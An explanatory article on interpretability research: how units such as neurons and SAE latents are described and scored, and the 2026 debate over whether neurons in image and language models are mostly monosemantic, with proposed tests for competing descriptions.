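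The removal test should also discourage feature splitting. Suppose the units were "blue square" and "blue circle", and both responded to blue. On a blue square, the "blue circle" unit would still add to the output, so we could not safely remove it.

The researchers applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder latents and showed less splitting. Some pieces spanned several attention heads, which researchers usually study one at a time. As a further test, the researchers edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and the edits had the effects they expected.

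This ties units to the computation more closely than an SAE does, but the data still influence which units the method finds. If the inputs to our small matrix were usually pairs such as (5, 5) and (5, −5), the split into sum and difference would need only one piece per input, and the method would favor it even though the weights were the same. Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that the approach assumes real networks have true mechanisms at all.

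### Choosing between concepts that both work

Causal tests can help decide how finely to divide concepts. Suppose one layer represents a red triangle, and a later layer triggers an alarm for red things and a bell for triangles. If we swap in the colour from a blue square and the network still rings the bell but no longer triggers the alarm, that would show it can use colour separately from shape. If the network had only learned responses to whole combinations of colour and shape, the swap might produce behaviour that fits neither input.

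But success doesn't rule out "red triangle" as a concept. Swapping colour and shape together also works, so an algorithm with one variable for the combination passes every test it defines. The algorithm with two variables also predicts what happens when we change only the colour or only the shape, which is a reason to prefer it when we want to know how the network handles new combinations.

The purpose also determines how much a dormant pathway matters. A direction that works only through a dormant pathway may be good enough for changing a model's behaviour. It would be a poor choice for monitoring, because on ordinary inputs its reading comes from a part of the activations that the model does not use, and the reading may stop tracking the behaviour when the inputs change.

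## Whether a unit has one meaning or several

Causal tests can show that a network uses a neuron or an SAE latent, but a researcher still has to say what the unit stands for. According to one proposal, a unit carries one concept if a single description in words predicts when it is active. Almost any unit passes this test if the description can be as broad as we like. In October 2026 this problem became central to a dispute over whether researchers had misunderstood polysemantic neurons for years.

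### Writing and scoring descriptions

Language models now write most descriptions of units. The website Neuronpedia publishes them, and in November 2026 its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced a collection covering 8.6 million neurons in nine models. One unit can receive very different descriptions. For a latent in the open language model Qwen3-32B, Neuronpedia lists "the impact, the most, the risks" from one automated method, while another method describes it as a detector of common function words, especially "the" and forms of "to be".

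Researchers choose between descriptions by scoring them. In simulation, a language model reads the description and predicts how active the unit will be on each token. A common score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Two other methods, which researchers also use for SAE latents, test only whether the model can predict if a passage (detection) or a word (fuzzing) activates the unit.

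Suppose a neuron is fully active on the 1% of tokens that concern cats and the 1% that concern cars, and silent on all others. The description "cats" misses half of this activity, but it still has a correlation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.98}{0.02 \times 0.99}} \approx 0.70 .$$

For a rarely active neuron, a description that misses a share $f$ of the activity and has no false positives scores about $\sqrt{1-f}$. Even with a score of 0.8, the neuron could have a second meaning that accounts for 36% of its activity. If a neuron responds to exactly cats and cars, the description "cats or cars" scores 1, although most people would say it names two concepts.

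PRISM, which Kopf and colleagues introduced in 2025, allows several descriptions per unit. It collects passages that strongly activate the unit, groups those with similar meanings, and has a language model describe each group. *NeuronScope* (2026) expresses a similar idea as a mixture. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of passages that strongly activate a neuron, then

$$\mathcal{D} = \mathcal{D}_1 \cup \dots \cup \mathcal{D}_K ,$$

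where each part activates the neuron because of a different concept and gets its own description. A neuron with one meaning has $K = 1$.

Grouping the passages that activate a neuron avoids descriptions like "cats or cars", but whether the neuron has one meaning or several then depends on how we form the groups. If we group passages by topic, cats and cars go into separate groups even if the neuron responds to something they share. With fine enough groups, almost any neuron will count as having several meanings.

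### The neuron for cat faces and car fronts

Neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, is at the centre of the dispute. In 2020 a group led by Chris Olah presented it as a clear case of polysemanticity. They described it as responding to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs, in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*.

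Nick Cammarata, a co-author of the 2020 paper who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026 that the field had misread this neuron and others like it. He now describes it as a detector of V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate it, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

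Cammarata first wrote that this was not a cat-and-car neuron. In a revision on 30 October, he clarified that it does detect cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. If the neuron responds only to V shapes, a cat's face and a folded napkin with the same outline should activate it equally. If it also responds to other signs of a cat, the face should activate it more, and "V shape" would be an incomplete description.

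### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation. As a neuron learns, it comes to respond to something related to what it already detects, then to something related to that, so the first and last inputs can have little in common. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

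Under superposition, by contrast, concepts can share a neuron simply because they rarely occur together. Many pairings would then work almost equally well, so we would learn little from the ones found in a particular network. We could compare the explanations by training the same network several times from different starting points. The pairings should differ between runs if they are arbitrary, but many should recur if they follow similarities in the data.

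Cammarata's main evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. When he changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, keeping the training data and model size the same, 99 to 100% of them were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars, much as SAE latents split when the dictionary grows.

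Cammarata also reinterprets the 2020 paper's example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. The paper assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this combination. Cammarata now finds that none do, and he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

These results make arbitrary packing a less convincing explanation for InceptionV1. But a neuron with related meanings doesn't rule out superposition, which can also group related concepts, as it did with "December" and "Christmas" in Prieto and colleagues' toy model.

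Superposition could also remain elsewhere in a language model even if each neuron had only one meaning. In GPT-2 XL, all 307,200 neurons write to a hidden state with 1,600 dimensions. If each neuron had a different meaning and we counted each meaning as a feature, the hidden state would have to carry 192 features per dimension.

Mixed neurons can also arise without superposition. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) studied an image classifier that describes each class with at most five features, giving each feature a weight of 0 or 1. They argue that this design prevents superposition among these features. When they trained the classifier on photographs of birds and cars, some features still responded to both.

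To split features that responded to both birds and cars, researchers grouped the pictures that activated each feature by which ReLU neurons inside the network were on. This separated birds from cars perfectly for every such feature. But it is weak evidence that each feature had two meanings, because pictures of birds and cars would probably produce different on/off patterns even if the feature responded to a shape they shared.

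The effect on the classifier's predictions is stronger evidence. Norrenbrock and colleagues had the classifier return a set of possible classes for each picture, large enough to contain the right class 88% of the time. On ImageNet, splitting the features reduced the average size of these sets by about a third. The network had therefore lost useful information by merging the different cases.

### Counting neurons with one job

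Cammarata's wider claim rests on audits of language models. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have a single main job, although many of these also respond to a few related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and he cannot yet explain the remaining 2 to 4%.

A neuron in Qwen3-32B has two poles because its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Such neurons compute

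$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u ,$$

where $g$ and $u$ are two different weighted sums of the layer's inputs. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into numbers near zero, so $g$ works as a gate. With $g = 4$, the activation is 11.8 if $u = 3$ and −11.8 if $u = -3$. With $g = -4$, its size is only about 0.2 in either case.

Counting poles makes neurons look more single-purpose than counting whole neurons would. If 10% of poles fail the test, then between 80 and 90% of neurons have one main job at each pole, depending on how often both poles of the same neuron fail. Even these neurons might have one job at the positive pole and an unrelated one at the negative pole. Such a neuron would count as two successes in an audit of poles but could count as one failure in an audit of neurons.

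The results also depend on how weak an activation we include. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly on stories about other voyages and technologies of the time, such as steam engines. He acknowledges that the share of neurons with one meaning depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what we count as "one thing". When he considers only strong activations, he estimates from small samples that closer to 97% of neurons don't respond to arbitrary mixtures.

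GPT-2 XL is better for comparing the new audits with earlier work, because a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI examined it in 2023. That project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% have just one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times.

| Audit | Units | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
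| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons | The description predicts the activations | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles | One main job, often with related offshoots | Roughly 90% |

The sample of 500 is large enough, since chance would typically shift the result by no more than about 4 percentage points either way. But the two percentages for GPT-2 XL measure different things. In 2023 a description had to predict the neuron's activations, while in 2026 the neuron had to have one main meaning. A neuron like the one for the Titanic could easily pass the 2026 test and fail the 2023 one, because "the Titanic" does not predict its activity on steam engines.

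Better tools probably explain part of the increase too. Both audits were of GPT-2 XL, so a difference between networks can't explain it. Scoring the new descriptions with the 2023 method would show how much of the increase comes from better descriptions and how much from the new standard.

### What neurons contribute

Goodfire's companion paper puts less weight on whether a neuron's inputs look alike. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and which later ones use its output, then grouped these connections into "modes", each with its own role in the computation. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for almost all of their effect. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

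They also tested whether it is reasonable to focus on strong activations. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero at each step increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so most of the information the model uses to predict ordinary text seems to be in the strongest activations. The 2.9% is an average over ordinary text, so it could hide a rare behaviour that depends on weak activations.

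AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- *Detection.* A language model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- *Simulation.* The researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired at best.
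- *Writing new text.* Agents used the description to write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

A description can score high on detection and still produce many false alarms, as with the rules that Zhang and colleagues tested on balanced samples. For a neuron that fires in one passage out of 1,000, 95% accuracy could mean about 50 false alarms for every correct hit. Testing the neuron on newly written text is a better way to check whether the description holds beyond the examples it was based on, though it doesn't show whether the description is complete.

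In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic studied what neurons add to the model's hidden state. A neuron adds its activation multiplied by a fixed vector, so its contribution always lies along the same line, whatever made it fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

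One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model's output toward "John" in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John. If we grouped the prompts by topic, as PRISM does with passages, we would probably conclude that the neuron has two unrelated meanings.

Whether "John" is one concept here depends on what we want the neuron for. "John" is a good label if we want to know which word the neuron makes more likely, but someone who used the neuron to detect discussions of hacking would get false alarms from Bible studies. Shone and Dunlap found a similar difference in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* when they selected neurons for safety tasks. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods but were usually worse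 than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

Another common argument for SAEs is that they can explain a behaviour with fewer units than neurons can. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that explanations using neurons needed just as few units. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject, as in "the keys are". However, this doesn't show how many meanings each neuron has, because a neuron that is essential for choosing between "is" and "are" can still do something unrelated in another text.

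### How loose the standard can be

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found Cammarata's work interesting but objected that its definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he does not think the work significantly changes the overall picture of interpretability.

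The standard for counting meanings matters because a neuron's meanings can be related and its activation still ambiguous. The history of the "diy" neuron explains how its meanings came to share a neuron, but it doesn't help someone who sees the neuron fire tell whether the text contains the letters "iy" or concerns home repairs.

Nanda also worries that a good explanation of part of a neuron's role doesn't guarantee that we have explained all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a harmful plan when it is active with a neuron for socks, and someone who knew what each neuron meant could still miss the plan.

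*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* attributes much of the disagreement to researchers using five different criteria for "one meaning". A unit might qualify because it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a concept, has a short description, plays one causal role, or has no smaller parts. The "John" neuron's inputs don't form a coherent set if we compare their topics, but the neuron may still play one causal role.

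The paper argues that a unit needs to meet only two requirements to have one meaning. It must match one variable that affects the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The second requirement depends on how detailed an explanation we want, so two researchers could apply the definition correctly and still disagree about whether the V-shape neuron has one meaning.

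Cammarata calls monosemanticity "almost the wrong question" in a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. He compares neurons to a program's control flow and would instead ask what each one lets through and what it keeps out. We would still need to describe what each neuron lets through, and that description could also be too broad.

### Limits on a unifying description

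Any set of inputs has something in common. If a neuron activates for cats, cars and pool tables, the description "things that appear in photographs" covers all three, but it also covers everything that doesn't activate the neuron. At the other extreme, a list of all the pictures that activate the neuron fits perfectly without explaining anything.

One way to rule out both extremes is to count the bits needed to write a description and correct its mistakes. Suppose a neuron responds to 100 pictures out of 10,000. Picking out those 100 without a description takes about 803 bits. "Things that appear in photographs" applies to all 10,000, so picking out the 100 still takes 803 bits. If "V shapes" applies to 1,000 pictures, including the right 100, picking them out takes only 464. That saves 339 bits, much more than it takes to write the phrase. A list of the 100 pictures needs no corrections,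 but writing it takes about 803 bits, so it saves nothing.

This calculation penalises descriptions that are too broad or too long, but it does not always favour one concept over two, because "cat faces or car fronts" is also short. To choose between that description and "V shapes", we need inputs on which their predictions differ.

Hyperdimensional describes a hypothetical neuron that fires for shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, racing-bicycle parts, warships and insulin, and offers an explanation: all of these are made in Italy. We could test this explanation by replacing Italian kiwifruit with kiwifruit from New Zealand. If the neuron still fires, "made in Italy" is a coincidence noticed after the fact.

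Cammarata's essay describes a neuron in a large language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses containing base64. When he decoded the base64, he found words with "pr". This explanation can be tested, because base64 encodes the same letters differently depending on their position. At the start of a string, "pro" becomes "cHJv", while a space followed by "pr" becomes "IHBy". A neuron that responds to "pr" in encoded text should fire on both. One that responds only to some common encoded strings would probably not fire on the less common form.

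### A test for the V shape

Researchers could test the V-shape neuron in a similar way. They would first have to fix both descriptions, including a rule for how sharp a V has to be. Then they would collect new pictures without looking at the neuron's activations:

| Picture | Prediction of "V shapes" | Prediction of "cat faces or car fronts" |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed face of a cat | Active | Active |
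| V-shaped flame | Active | Silent |
| Boxy van seen from the front | Silent | Active |
| Snail's shell | Silent | Silent |

Only the flame and the van can distinguish between the descriptions. IBTimes UK reports that V-shaped flames do activate the neuron, which supports the V-shape description. But examples found while searching for a common theme are weaker evidence than pictures chosen after the theme is proposed. The new pictures should also include cat legs, which were part of the 2020 description and do not always form a V.

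A more precise version would edit one property at a time. An image generator could make a cat's pointed face rounder while leaving its fur, eyes and background alone, or turn the face into a mask while keeping it pointed. If the neuron responds to shape alone, the first edit should stop the neuron from responding and the second should barely change its activation. If both edits reduce its activation, it responds to a combination of shape and object, as the October revision might suggest.

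The test also needs ordinary photographs, in the proportions in which they naturally occur. Collars, tree branches and road markings often form a V, so a neuron that ignores most of them needs a narrower description than "V shapes". If exceptions keep having to be added to the narrower description, it will eventually take more words to write than it saves.

A useful control for an audit of many neurons would be to mix the top pictures or passages of two unrelated neurons and give them to the language model that writes the descriptions as if they came from one neuron. If the model produced a convincing common theme for 40% of these mixtures, a finding that 70% of real neurons have one meaning would be much less impressive. If it almost never did, loose descriptions would be unlikely to explain the 70%.

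The choice of new inputs also matters for language models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that an explanation is useful mainly if it predicts what a model does in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing Goodfire's descriptions on nonsense text, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns the model must learn within a single prompt. A description that works on ordinary web pages but fails on these would be little help in finding unexpected behaviour.

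### Concepts without a human name

A unit can also fail every test of this kind because people have no words for what it represents. A network might consistently divide the world in a way that we don't, and our best description of the unit would then be long and full of exceptions. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* notes that a model could consist of basic features even if many of them did not correspond to especially interpretable concepts. So we can't tell from a poor description score whether a neuron mixes several concepts or carries a single one that is new to us.

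Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed in 2025 that people and models should share new words for such concepts. They tested the idea by training vectors to represent new words in a language model. One word made the model's answers longer and another made them more varied. The experiment shows that a model can learn a new word from people. It doesn't show that people can learn a new concept from a model, because they can already name length and variety.

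Schut and colleagues searched the activations of the chess program AlphaZero for directions that distinguish its preferred lines of play from worse ones. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to a weaker version of AlphaZero. After training on example positions, the weaker version had to choose better moves in other positions that involved the same concept. They also removed concepts that seemed too close to what human games already contain.

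Four leading grandmasters then took the place of the weaker program. They first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions. All four improved, and nobody had to put the concepts into words, although a person can describe individual moves and plans.

This replaces the requirement for a name with a test on unseen examples, much like the test for the V shape. Someone who has learned the concept should recognise it in positions they have never studied. The evidence from the grandmasters is limited because there were only four, and all of them saw AlphaZero's solutions. Some of the improvement could have come from practice or from adjusting to the program's general style.

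Whether a concept can be taught also depends on the student. A grandmaster may learn from a few chess positions what a beginner could not learn from hundreds, so a concept that some people can understand may still be too hard for most of the people who would need to check the network.
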